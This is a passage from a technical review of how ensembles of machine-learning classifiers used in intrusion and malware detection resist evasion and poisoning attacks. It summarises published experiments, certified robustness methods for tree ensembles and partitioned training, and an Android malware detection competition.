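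The ensemble of neural networks resisted HopSkipJump better than the other ensembles, but judging by its published scores, it wrongly flagged about 15% of benign traffic, compared with about 2% for the ensemble of trees. When the attacker knew its gradient, FGSM succeeded 98.5% of the time.

HopSkipJump did better than ZOO partly because Zhang, Liu and Dong set different limits on the two attacks. They limited the total change across all features for HopSkipJump and the change to each feature for ZOO. HopSkipJump could therefore make one large change to a single feature, which is what an attacker needs to cross a tree's cut-off.

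Different limits on what the attacker could change probably also explain much of the gap between the two studies. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras let the attacker change only 22 features, mostly to do with timing, by at most 20% each, and rejected any record whose averages and extremes were no longer consistent with each other. HopSkipJump got only 12.1% of records past their ensemble. Even single networks held up fairly well under these rules, with attack success rates of at most 35.7%. How much an attacker can change without breaking the intrusion may therefore matter more than whether the detector is an ensemble.

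Zhang, Liu and Dong also designed an adaptive attack that mixes several methods, using Bayesian optimisation, a search that learns from earlier trials, to find the best proportions. Mixtures of ZOO and a related method succeeded more than half the time against all three ensembles. This figure understates the danger, since HopSkipJump alone had beaten two of the ensembles almost every time. Their only attack on complete malware files targeted a single neural network, so they did not show how well the ensembles would detect altered programs that still run.

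The query attacks on the three networks needed between about 200 and 42,000 queries for each record, many of them nearly identical. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras therefore propose looking for series of similar queries and blocking the sender. This works only if the attacker has to query the defender's own system, because someone with a copy of the detector can make the queries in private.

### Training on attacks from several models

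Despite its name, ensemble adversarial training in its original form produces a single model. Tramèr and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to fix a problem with ordinary adversarial training, where the model being trained also generates the attacks. Such a model can learn to make those attacks weak instead of learning to resist strong ones. Ensemble adversarial training adds attacks computed on other, fixed models, so the model being trained cannot influence their strength. The method mainly protects against transfer attacks.

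Engineers can also retrain each member of an ensemble on manipulated records. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras did this with their three networks, using about 3.5 million records that they had generated using all three. They then retested each detector on the records that had fooled it before. When the task was to separate benign from malicious traffic, between 40% and 53% of these records still fooled the individual networks, but 82% still fooled the ensemble. The records that had got past all three networks were presumably the hardest to catch. Retraining also raised the ensemble's false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 1.1%.

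Zhang, Liu and Dong use the same term for training on several attack methods. They found that training on one method could leave a detector highly vulnerable to another. On CICIDS2017, a detector trained on FGSM stopped nearly all attacks except those made with JSMA, which changes a few influential features. It stopped only 4% of the JSMA attacks. Mixing six methods in equal parts did not solve the problem, so they used Bayesian optimisation to find proportions that let the detector catch as many malicious inputs as possible, whichever of the six methods altered them.

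The resulting detectors stopped 82% to 98% of the strongest attacks on four data sets, while the equal mixture stopped 5% to 49%. Zhang, Liu and Dong describe the attacker as adaptive. But in every case the result equals the detector's worst result against the six individual methods, so the attacker apparently only chose the most effective of the six. The defender had trained on all six, so the test does not show how the detectors would do against a seventh.

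In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, Li and Li (2020) used a similar approach for neural network ensembles that detect Android malware. Their attacker could draw on several methods and several sets of permitted edits, and they trained the networks against the strongest resulting attack. They found that combining networks helped when each was already fairly robust, but attacks that combined methods could still evade the improved detectors.

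### Omni and the unexpected model

Shu and colleagues designed *Omni* for attackers who do not adapt. An engineer tuning a neural network typically trains many versions with different settings, such as the number of layers, and keeps the most accurate one. Omni assumes the attacker will target that version, so it builds an ensemble from others that are nearly as accurate but have very different settings, to make the attack less likely to transfer.

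They tested this on five data sets of network traffic, Android malware and PDF files, with six attack variants on each. The table averages their 30 results.

| Defence | Accuracy on manipulated inputs |
|---|---|
| Single model | 50% |
| Ensemble of randomly chosen versions | 48% |
| Ensemble of distant versions, equal weights | 63% |
| Single model with adversarial training | 64% |
| Ensemble of distant versions, tuned weights (Omni) | 75% |

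An ensemble of randomly chosen versions gave no protection on average. Choosing versions far from the attacker's target helped about as much as adversarial training, and the benefit shrank when Shu and colleagues reduced that distance. Tuning the weights to maximise accuracy under attack added the last 12 percentage points. A defender who has not seen the attack might not achieve the same gain.

Shu and colleagues state that they make no claim about adaptive attacks. An attacker who knew about Omni could train a similar collection of versions and target many of them at once, or run a query attack on the ensemble's decisions. The results therefore support keeping the attacker uncertain about the model, but they provide little evidence about how well the defence holds up once the attacker learns how it works.

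### Disagreement as an alarm

An ensemble can also use disagreement among its members as a warning. Members often disagree about inputs unlike those they were trained on, so the detector can label such an input "uncertain" and send it for closer inspection. *When a Tree Falls* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2016) tested this with PDFrate, a random forest that detects malicious PDF files from 202 features of their structure. PDFrate's score is the share of its trees that vote "malicious", and Smutz and Stavrou treated scores between 25% and 75% as uncertain.

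The attacks came from two earlier studies. In one, attackers added decoy elements to malicious files to make them resemble benign ones. In the other, they hid malicious content inside benign files. A version of PDFrate trained on 10,000 files was tested on 100 malicious files of each kind, and the table shows how many it classified as benign.

| Attack | Plain majority vote | With the "uncertain" label |
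|---|---|---|
| Decoys, attacker knows the features | 72 | 2 |
| Decoys, attacker also knows the training data | 74 | 10 |
| Decoys, attacker also knows the type of classifier | 85 | 7 |
| Decoys, attacker knows all three | 95 | 33 |
| Hidden script | 97 | 30 |
| Hidden program | 99 | 77 |
| Hidden PDF file | 100 | 93 |

A second version, trained on more than 100,000 files, flagged every hidden script and program as malicious or uncertain but still passed 81 of the 100 hidden PDF files. PDFrate does not unpack compressed data, so its trees received no information about the malicious file inside that could make their votes differ.

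Smutz and Stavrou ran both versions on 100,000 files from a real network, 273 of them malicious. The smaller version left 1.6% of the benign files undecided and the larger one 0.46%. Their conclusion mentions only 0.2%, which matches the smaller version after retraining. Because malicious files were rare, they made up only 19 of the 1,630 files that the smaller version left undecided and none of the larger version's 455. An analyst checking these files for attacks would have spent nearly all of the time on harmless documents.

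The uncertain files were more useful for retraining. Smutz and Stavrou ran the smaller version on 10,000 further files, then expanded its training data with only the 200 it had labelled uncertain or malicious. This improved its results on benign files almost as much as adding all 10,000.

Much of the protection comes from a lower threshold. If uncertain files count as caught, the detector effectively flags every file that gets more than 25% of the votes for "malicious", instead of 50%. With the larger version, this cut the share of decoy attacks that got through from 84% to 7%, but raised the share of benign files flagged or marked uncertain from 0.15% to 0.51%. The separate label is still useful because an operator can send uncertain files to a slower test instead of blocking them.

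The same issue affects their test on Android malware. They withheld one family of malware at a time from the training data, and their random forest flagged or questioned an average of 83% of each withheld family, compared with 51% for the original single model. But the forest also flagged or questioned 4.9% of benign apps, while the single model flagged about 1%. A fair comparison would have let the single model flag as many benign apps as the forest.

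Smutz and Stavrou also found that the source of diversity matters. They built ensembles of 100 support vector machines and attacked them by following the gradient of a single support vector machine. When each member used a random 10% of the features, the ensemble flagged or questioned 99 of 100 malicious files from an attacker who knew only the features. When each used 12.5%, the ensemble caught only five. When each used all the features but trained on a random part of the data, it caught none. The defence can therefore work with random subsets of the features, but a small change in the settings may remove the protection.

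They argue that a gradient attack on such an ensemble is infeasible because the ensemble has no single predictable boundary. Their test does not establish this, because it attacked one machine rather than all 100 together. Warren He and colleagues got past a similar alarm in feature squeezing by making the model give the same wrong answer for the different versions of each image.

An attacker who knew about PDFrate's uncertain range would aim for a score below 25% instead of 50%. PDFrate's public website returned the exact score, which would show the attacker how much further it had to drop. Smutz and Stavrou suggest that operators hide such scores, which would slow the attacker down. But the HopSkipJump attack needs only the classifier's labels, and it fooled a random forest 97.9% of the time in Zhang, Liu and Dong's test.

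## Guarantees that can be proved for tree ensembles and for bagging

When an attack on an ensemble fails, a better attack might still succeed. For some ensembles, researchers can rule this out with a certificate, a proof that no manipulation within a stated limit can change a prediction. They can prove this for evasion attacks on ensembles of trees, and for poisoning attacks on ensembles whose members learn from separate data.

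### The smallest change that evades a tree ensemble

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a cut-off, so two inputs on the same side of every cut-off get the same score. The cut-offs of all the trees divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, and the ensemble's score is constant within each box. Finding the smallest change that evades the ensemble therefore requires finding the nearest box that it labels benign.

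Suppose an intrusion detector adds the scores of three stumps, which are trees with a single test, and flags a connection if the total is above 0. The detector uses two features, each ranging from 0 to 1.

| Stump | Test | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duration below 0.55 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| 2 | Duration below 0.65 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Packet rate below 0.15 | −1.0 | +0.7 |

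A malicious connection with a duration of 0.60 and a packet rate of 0.35 scores 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.5. The cut-offs divide duration into three ranges and packet rate into two, which makes six boxes. Only two boxes have a total below 0, and both have a packet rate below 0.15. Lowering the packet rate by just over 0.20 still leaves a score of 0.8, so the attacker also has to move the duration by about 0.05.

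Real detectors have far too many boxes to check one by one. A single cut-off on each of 784 features already makes 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

1. Each distinct test gets a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. Tests on the same feature have to agree, since a duration below 0.55 is also below 0.65.
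2. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input ends up there. Exactly one leaf per tree can be 1, and it has to fit the tests on the path to it.
3. The scores of the chosen leaves must add up to a total that changes the label.
4. The solver looks for the smallest change to the input that meets these conditions.

A solver can rule out large groups of boxes at once, and if it finishes, it has proved that no smaller change works. However, it may not finish. Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast for every tree ensemble.

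They tested the method on classifiers that distinguish handwritten twos from sixes. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees misclassified 0.25% of the test digits and a random forest 0.20%, compared with 1.5% for two linear models. Yet the tree ensembles were the easiest of all the models to evade, whether they measured a change by the number of pixels altered, the sum of the alterations, the straight-line distance or the largest alteration to any pixel. For the neural network and the support vector machine, they had to use approximate searches, which may miss the smallest change, so those two models may have looked somewhat harder to evade than they were. This does not apply to the linear models, because the solver found their smallest changes exactly.

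Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, repeated the exact search on a boosted ensemble with the same settings. On average, changing each pixel by at most 6.4% of the range from black to white was enough to change the ensemble's prediction. A query attack on the same model needed 16.8%, so relying on that attack would have overestimated the ensemble's robustness by a factor of 2.6.

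Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to harden the boosted trees by retraining. In each round of boosting, they altered up to 28 pixels of every training digit to fool the current ensemble, and added the altered digits to the training data with their correct labels. After 1,000 rounds and more than 11 million altered digits, the new ensemble was slightly more accurate than the old one, and evading it seemed to require changing many more pixels. But by the other three measures, it was easier to evade than the old one.

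The solver could not finish on the hardened model even after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues used the best evasion it had found within an hour. A smaller evasion may exist, in which case the gain is smaller than reported and the losses are larger. Chen and colleagues suggest that the hardening failed because the first trees in the sequence never learned from the later attacks but stayed in the ensemble.

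### Choosing splits for the worst case

Chen and colleagues changed how each tree chooses its tests. An ordinary algorithm picks the cut-off that best separates the training examples. In one of their illustrations, the best cut-off classifies eight of ten points correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that an attacker could push every one to the wrong side. Another cut-off classifies only seven correctly, but it still gets seven right after an attack. Their algorithm scores each cut-off by how well it separates the examples after the attacker moves the nearby ones, so it chooses the second.

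Finding the attacker's best move exactly would take too long, because each example near the split could go to either side. For boosted trees, the algorithm therefore compares only four cases, in which these examples all stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or all switch sides. It uses the case with the worst score.

On the twos and sixes, this raised the smallest change that evaded the model from 6.4% to 31.5% of the pixel range, and accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. On a collection of web spam, a query attack needed roughly twice as large a change, 4.9% of each feature's range instead of 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.3%. The exact search did not finish in time on the web spam, so smaller changes may also evade the model there.

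Chen and colleagues also trained single trees in this way, but with a different splitting score. They give exact results for both single trees and boosted ensembles on two small medical data sets, so readers can see what the ensemble contributes. The table shows the average smallest evading change as a share of each feature's range.

| Model | Breast cancer: accuracy | Breast cancer: smallest change | Diabetes: accuracy | Diabetes: smallest change |
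|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single tree | 94.2% | 17.3% | 74.7% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 96.4% | 20.1% | 77.3% | 4.7% |
| Robust single tree | 94.8% | 46.3% | 68.8% | 20.3% |
| Robust boosted trees | 97.8% | 40.6% | 78.6% | 11.4% |

Worst-case splits at least doubled the change an attacker needed, with or without boosting. Boosting made the models more accurate, but the robust single trees were harder to evade than the robust ensembles. The average change was calculated only over examples that a model classified correctly, which favours the less accurate single trees, and each data set had at most 154 test records. Still, these results provide no evidence that the robustness comes from combining trees.

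### Exact guarantees for boosted stumps

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the worst case is easy to compute if every tree is a stump. Each stump uses only one feature, and if the limit on the attacker's changes applies to each feature separately, the attacker can change each feature independently. One can therefore group the stumps by feature, find the lowest score the attacker can reach for each group, and add the results.

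In the intrusion example, suppose the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.10. The duration can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70. Stumps 1 and 2 together give 0.4 below 0.55, 1.8 between 0.55 and 0.65, and 0.5 from 0.65 up, so their lowest combined score is 0.4. The packet rate can't fall below 0.25, so stump 3 still gives 0.7. The total can't fall below 1.1, which proves that the detector will flag the connection. The table also covers a limit of 0.25 on the change to each feature.

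| | Unmodified | Worst case, changes up to 0.10 | Worst case, changes up to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (stumps 1 and 2) | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Packet rate (stump 3) | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.1 | −0.6 |

The calculation is exact, so with the larger limit it also proves that an evasion exists. It takes only slightly longer than sorting the stumps by their cut-offs.

Larger trees mix several features, so this shortcut no longer works. Andriushchenko and Hein instead take the lowest leaf score that the attacker can reach in each tree separately and add these scores. The true score can't be lower than this sum, but it may be higher. For the three stumps with a limit of 0.10, the method gives −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.7 = −0.2, because it lets the duration be below 0.55 for one stump and above 0.65 for another. It therefore fails to prove that the connection is safe, even though it is.

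They also trained boosted trees to do well on this cautious sum. The table shows the results on the twos and sixes when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 30% of its range. The last column is exact and includes digits the model misclassified without any attack.

| Training method for boosted trees | Errors on unmodified digits | Errors the attacker can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4% | 89.6% |
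| Adversarial training | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Andriushchenko and Hein | 0.7% | 3.8% |

The cautious sum gave an upper limit of 4.1% for their own trees, close to the exact 3.8%, but 100% for the ordinary trees, so the method works best on models trained for it. In their experiments, robust trees also did better than robust stumps, which the attacker could fool on about 9% of the digits.

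Digit images are a favourable case because most of their pixels are almost black or almost white. An attacker who can change a pixel by 0.3 cannot push these pixels across a cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7, and nearly all the robust trees' cut-offs were in that range. On a genetic data set without this advantage, robust training reduced the errors an attacker could cause from 37.6% to 21.3%, but raised errors on unmodified data from 3.4% to 6.9%.

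Later methods model the attacker in more detail. *Treant* (2019) lets engineers write rules for which features an attacker can change and in which direction, then assigns each training example to whichever side of a split causes the larger loss. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), this flexibility makes training slow because the algorithm must solve an optimisation problem for every split. GROOT, a later method, is faster and lets engineers set a separate limit for each feature. Such limits suit security data, where an attacker may control the size of outgoing packets but not the server's replies.

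### Proofs for intrusion detectors

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) applied Kantchelian's exact search to a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300, using a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. Every detector had a false-positive rate of about 1%. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mainly the size, number and timing of packets sent by the attacker's own machine. Of the two limits on the size of these changes, the smaller let the attacker roughly double a typical feature and the larger let the attacker multiply it by about five.

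The table compares the two tree ensembles with two neural networks. The figures for the trees are minimum detection rates that the solver proved on a sample of malicious records. The figures for the networks are detection rates under the strongest attack Zaro tried, so a better attack might lower them.

| Detector | Detected, smaller limit | Detected, larger limit | Detected, attack family absent from training |
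|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | At least 99.8% | At least 98.8% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | At least 99.3% | 40.2% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |

These results differ greatly from those of Zhang, Liu and Dong, whose HopSkipJump attack nearly always fooled a random forest on the uncorrected data. The limits on the attacker probably explain most of the gap, since HopSkipJump could change one feature by a large amount, while Zaro capped the change to every feature and allowed no change to 40 of them. Zaro suspects that many of the trees' tests use features the attacker couldn't change, but did not check this.

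Most of the altered records in Zaro's other tests were inconsistent, for example because the bytes per second no longer matched the total bytes and the duration. This makes a successful attack less convincing, but it does not weaken a proof, because if no point within the limits evades the detector, no real connection within them does either. The proof does not cover larger changes, such as sending packets a hundred times more slowly.

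For the last column of the table, Zaro trained each detector without one family of attacks, such as port scans, and then tested it on that family. XGBoost resisted nearly every permitted change to attacks from families in its training data but missed most attacks from the family left out. An attacker may therefore do better by switching to a new kind of attack than by disguising an old one. Zaro did not test a decision tree on its own, so the experiment can't show whether the forest's robustness comes from combining trees.

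Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, use proofs to raise alarms instead. Their system, Iceman, runs a verification program on a trained tree ensemble to find the regions around known records where a small change flips the label. If a new record falls in or near such a region, Iceman treats it as a likely evasion and corrects the label. In four case studies with traffic from computers, household devices and cars, Iceman correctly classified 98% to 100% of a mixture of ordinary and manipulated records, compared with 74% to 100% for forests trained with GROOT.

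These figures aren't guarantees, because a new record can fall outside the regions found in advance. The attacks were also very small, changing a feature by at most 0.5% of its range, and they targeted the original detector without taking Iceman into account. An attacker who knew about Iceman could look for a change that avoids the regions. In one case study, Iceman wrongly flagged 4% of benign records, so most of its alarms would be false where attacks are rare.

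### Monotone malware detectors

In malware detection, as Pierazzi and colleagues point out, the size of a change matters less, and an attacker can often add code safely but takes a risk by removing any. An engineer can use this by choosing a monotone detector, whose maliciousness score never falls when a feature rises. If the attacker can only raise features, no sequence of additions will get a flagged file accepted.

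Ensembles preserve this property. If no tree's score can fall, the sum of the scores can't fall either. If no member's vote can change from "malicious" to "benign", the combined verdict can't change that way under the OR, majority or AND rule. A single monotone model has the same guarantee, so the reason to use an ensemble is accuracy.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, chose 40 features of Windows programs whose values are hard to lower automatically, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of functions it imports. They trained several models on these features and several on the much larger EMBER feature set. They then attacked 200 correctly detected malicious files with eight methods that keep the program working, limiting each attack to 60 seconds.

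| Model | Features | AUC | Files that resisted all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen | 0.923 | 99.0% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen | 0.762 | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 40 chosen | 0.690 | 100% |
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Random forest | EMBER | 0.962 | 81.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 0.927 | 73.5% |

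The guarantee made the detector less accurate at ranking files. With the 40 features, ordinary boosted trees ranked a random malicious file below a random benign one about 8% of the time, and monotone ones did so 24% of the time. One reason for such a loss is that a monotone detector can't treat a feature as a sign that a file is benign if an attacker could add that feature. If benign programs tend to import more functions than malware, for example, an ordinary detector can lower a file's malware score for having many imports, but a monotone one can't.

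The attacks made the ordinary boosted trees miss only two of the 200 files, so in this test the choice of features contributed far more to robustness than the monotone rule did. However, the 99% result applies only to those eight attacks, while the monotone trees' guarantee covers every attack that cannot lower a feature's value. The monotone tree ensemble was clearly more accurate than the monotone neural network.

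With the EMBER features, the monotone rule reduced accuracy and gave no protection. EMBER includes the proportion of each byte value in a file, and an attacker can lower one proportion by adding other bytes. Gimenez and colleagues therefore collected 1,033 examples of attacks and removed every EMBER feature that any of them had lowered. A random forest trained on the remaining features resisted all the attacks with an AUC of 0.952, slightly below the 0.962 it reached with all the features. This worked better in practice than the monotone trees, but it does not prove that the forest is robust, because a new attack might lower one of the remaining features, and an ordinary forest may lower its score when a feature increases.

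Some edits lower one feature and raise another, as when an attacker replaces a call to one Windows function with a call to an equivalent one. The sum of the two call counts stays the same, so a monotone detector can safely use it. Gimenez and colleagues built a neural network, ERDALT, that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It resisted 96% of them with an AUC of 0.930. Adding adversarial training raised the share resisted to 100% but lowered the AUC to 0.855.

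### Bagging against poisoned training data

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, proposed bagging as a defence against poisoning. They reasoned that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier, and earlier research had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially when resampling draws the most unusual examples less often. They tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and a web-based intrusion detector, and called the preliminary results very promising.

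Standard bagging dilutes poisoned data, but almost every member still trains on some of it. A bootstrap sample has about a 37% chance of missing a given poisoned example, but less than a 1% chance of missing all of them if there are five. The vote therefore helps only if a typical sample contains too little poison to mislead the member trained on it. Sampling unusual examples less often is a weaker defence if the attacker makes the poisoned examples look ordinary.

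### Certificates from separate training data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained a guarantee by assigning each training example to exactly one member, using a fixed formula based on the example's own content. For images, they used the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by the number of members. If the assignment depended on the order of the examples instead, inserting one example could shift all the later ones and change every member.

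Inserting or removing one example therefore changes the training data of only one member. In the worst case, that member switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If n₁ members vote for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the result is certain to survive

(n₁ − n₂)/2 insertions or removals, rounded down,

with a small correction if the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up.

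Suppose 101 members trained on separate data vote 71 to 30 that a file is malicious. Inserting or removing any 20 training examples cannot change the result, because each change switches at most one vote and 20 switches would still leave a majority of 51 to 50. A twenty-first change could alter the outcome. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may fall in a different member's training data, so the certificate covers only ten altered examples.

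The proof makes no assumption about what the poisoned examples contain or how the attacker chose them. It requires only that training be repeatable, so that training a member on the same data always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi ensured this by sorting the data and fixing the random numbers used in training.

Adding members allows larger certificates but leaves each member with less training data. The table shows how many insertions or removals the ensemble is guaranteed to withstand on at least half of the test images while classifying them correctly.

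| Data | Members | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood on half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

With 3,000 members, each network learned from about 20 digits and was wrong half the time, but the vote was right on 93.4% of the test digits. The photographs were harder to classify and needed more examples per member, so increasing the number of members from 50 to 250 reduced both the accuracy and the certificate, because too few members agreed on the right answer.

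Levine and Feizi did much better against an attacker who can only change labels. In that case, every member can learn features from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the members. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 1,000 members had an accuracy of 89.0%, and its predictions on half the test images withstood 392 changed labels. Because this version relies on the unlabelled data being trustworthy, it suits a company worried about careless or dishonest labelling, but not a malware detector whose training files come from attackers.

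Jia, Cao and Gong certified ordinary bagging at about the same time, in *Intrinsic certified robustness of bagging against data poisoning attacks* (2020). In a simplified version of the argument, each member learns from 100 examples drawn at random from 10,000, and an attacker alters 20 of the 10,000. A member's sample contains none of the 20 with probability (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the attack can affect at most about 18% of the members. If 71% of all possible members would vote "malicious" without the attack, at least about 53% still will after it.

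This works only because the samples are small. With ordinary bootstrap samples of 10,000 draws, practically every sample would contain some of the poison. The certificate is also probabilistic, because an engineer can train only some of the possible members and must estimate the 71% from their votes. Levine and Feizi report that its guarantees were typically smaller than those of their own method on both image data sets.

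### Recent improvements

The original certificate for changed labels assumes that one changed label is always enough to switch a member's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead analyses how many changed labels each member can withstand. Suppose that, in the 71-to-30 vote, 60 of the 71 members would each need at least two changed labels to switch. To switch the required 21 members, the attacker must change at least 31 labels, one for each of the 11 weaker members and two for each of ten others. The ensemble therefore withstands 30 changed labels instead of 20, without retraining.

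*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to graphs, where items are linked and one item may affect how a model treats its neighbours. It assigns each link to a member based on the features of the two items the link connects, so one poisoned link or label still affects only one member. Without such a rule, a change that reached three members would use up the ensemble's lead three times as fast.

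### Large attacks and altered inputs

Even a unanimous vote of k members can't withstand more than k/2 changes. To withstand poisoning equal to 1% of the training data, an ensemble therefore needs at least one member for every 50 examples, however large the data set is. For 10%, each member could train on only five examples. A spammer who can send thousands of messages to a filter that learns from incoming mail could easily make more than k/2 changes.

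The Lethal Dose Conjecture is that if accurate classification takes n clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if the conjecture is true, training ensemble members on separate data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the members use the most data-efficient learning method. Better defences would then mainly require members that learn from fewer examples.

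A poisoning certificate also covers only the exact input the members voted on. It guarantees that the poisoned ensemble gives this input the same label as an ensemble trained on clean data would. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that such ensembles therefore resist backdoor attacks only if adding the trigger to an input would not fool the clean ensemble. If an attacker pads the malicious file from the example, the 101 members vote again on the new version, and 61 of them may call it benign even though the training data is clean.

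## Competitions and deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers who proposed a defence also chose the attack, the data and the rival detectors. They do not make those choices in a competition, and a system in daily use faces attackers whom no researcher selected.

### The Android malware competition

ELSA, a European research project on safe and secure AI, ran a competition for Android malware detectors at SaTML 2025, a conference on trustworthy machine learning. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised it to compare detectors that rely on machine learning alone, so the rules excluded signatures and lists of known malware. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, then tested them on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022.

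To qualify, a detector had to flag no more than 1% of the benign apps, or 50 of the 5,000. This limit prevented detectors from winning just by flagging more apps, although those that stayed well below it gave up some detections.

The main track represented each app by about 1.46 million yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. The organisers' attack was a genetic algorithm guided by the detector's score. It began with features taken from benign apps and could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features per app. It could add but not remove some types of feature, because removing them might break the malware.

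In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the winning detector, which combines two neural networks. The table also includes each network alone, two baselines (SecSVM and DREBIN), and a random forest and an XGBoost model that they tested themselves.

| Detector | Benign apps flagged | Malware caught, unmodified | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
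| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Its stronger network alone | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Its weaker network alone | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Random forest | 0.40% | 54.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| XGBoost | 0.12% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

With 100 changes allowed, DeepTrust still caught 249 of the 1,250 malicious apps and SecSVM caught 68. The best non-baseline rival caught 29.

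The tree ensembles did badly. XGBoost caught almost three quarters of the unmodified malware but only two apps after 25 changes. It flagged six benign apps, so a lower threshold would have helped it somewhat. These results look very different from Zaro's proofs for tree ensembles in intrusion detection, probably because Zaro's attacker could alter 42 numbers within limits, while this one could choose from a huge number of features to switch on.

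SecSVM and DREBIN both use a single weighted sum, but SecSVM's training spreads the weight more evenly over the features. After 25 changes, SecSVM caught 15.0% of the malware and DREBIN caught 0.5%, which supports the old argument for even weights. Although SecSVM is a single model, it also did better than the random forest, a standard ensemble, at every level of attack and at nearly the same false-positive rate.

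Even the competition's winner missed more than a fifth of the malware before any attack. Tegegn and Rubin (2026) note that published F1 scores for Android detectors are typically around 95%, and that recent work has questioned how researchers obtained them. The competition was harder in at least one respect, because every test app was newer than the training data.

### What the winner gained from a second network

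DeepTrust's two networks have the same design but were trained differently. The stronger one had intensive adversarial training, with up to 100 features altered per app. Its training labels were also softened by averaging the true label with a random forest's prediction. If the forest gave a malicious app a probability of 0.8, the target was 0.9 instead of 1. The weaker network had milder adversarial training and raised fewer false alarms.

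The detector checks an app in this order:

1. If the stronger network's score is at least 0.78, flag the app.
2. Otherwise, if the weaker network's score is at least 0.5, flag the app.
3. Otherwise, if an anomaly detector responds to the app, pass it as benign.
4. Otherwise, flag the app if the stronger network's score is at least 0.5.

Without the third step, the system would be an OR rule and would flag at least as many benign apps as its stronger network does. The third step can clear apps that the stronger network scored between 0.5 and 0.78, which cut false alarms from that network's 85 to 49, one below the limit.

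The second network helped against this attack. The stronger network alone exceeded the 1% limit on false positives, and raising its threshold to comply could only have lowered its detection rate. Within the limit, it would therefore have caught at most about 12.4% of the malware after 100 changes, compared with 19.9% for the full system. The comparison after 25 changes is unclear, because the stronger network alone caught more malware than the full system but also produced more false alarms.

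The two networks alone caught 12.4% and 4.3%, which add up to 16.7%. So on at least 3% of the apps, the attack succeeded against each network separately but failed against the combination. Perhaps no set of 100 changes would have fooled both networks at once, or perhaps the search missed one that would have.

There is good reason to suspect the search. Suppose the stronger network scores an app at 0.80 and the weaker one at 0.95, and the system reports 0.80. If a change lowers the first score to 0.76, the system moves to its second step and reports 0.95. The attacker has made progress, but a search that favours low scores will tend to discard the change because the reported score has risen.

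Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues regard this unpredictability as part of the defence. The unpredictability would not stop an attacker who had both networks and worked on whichever score was higher. ELSA's rules describe an attacker who knows the model, but the organisers ran the same attack against every entrant and used only the reported score. An ensemble that obstructs an attacker's search can look robust until attackers work around the obstruction, as happened with the defence in "Ensemble everything everywhere".

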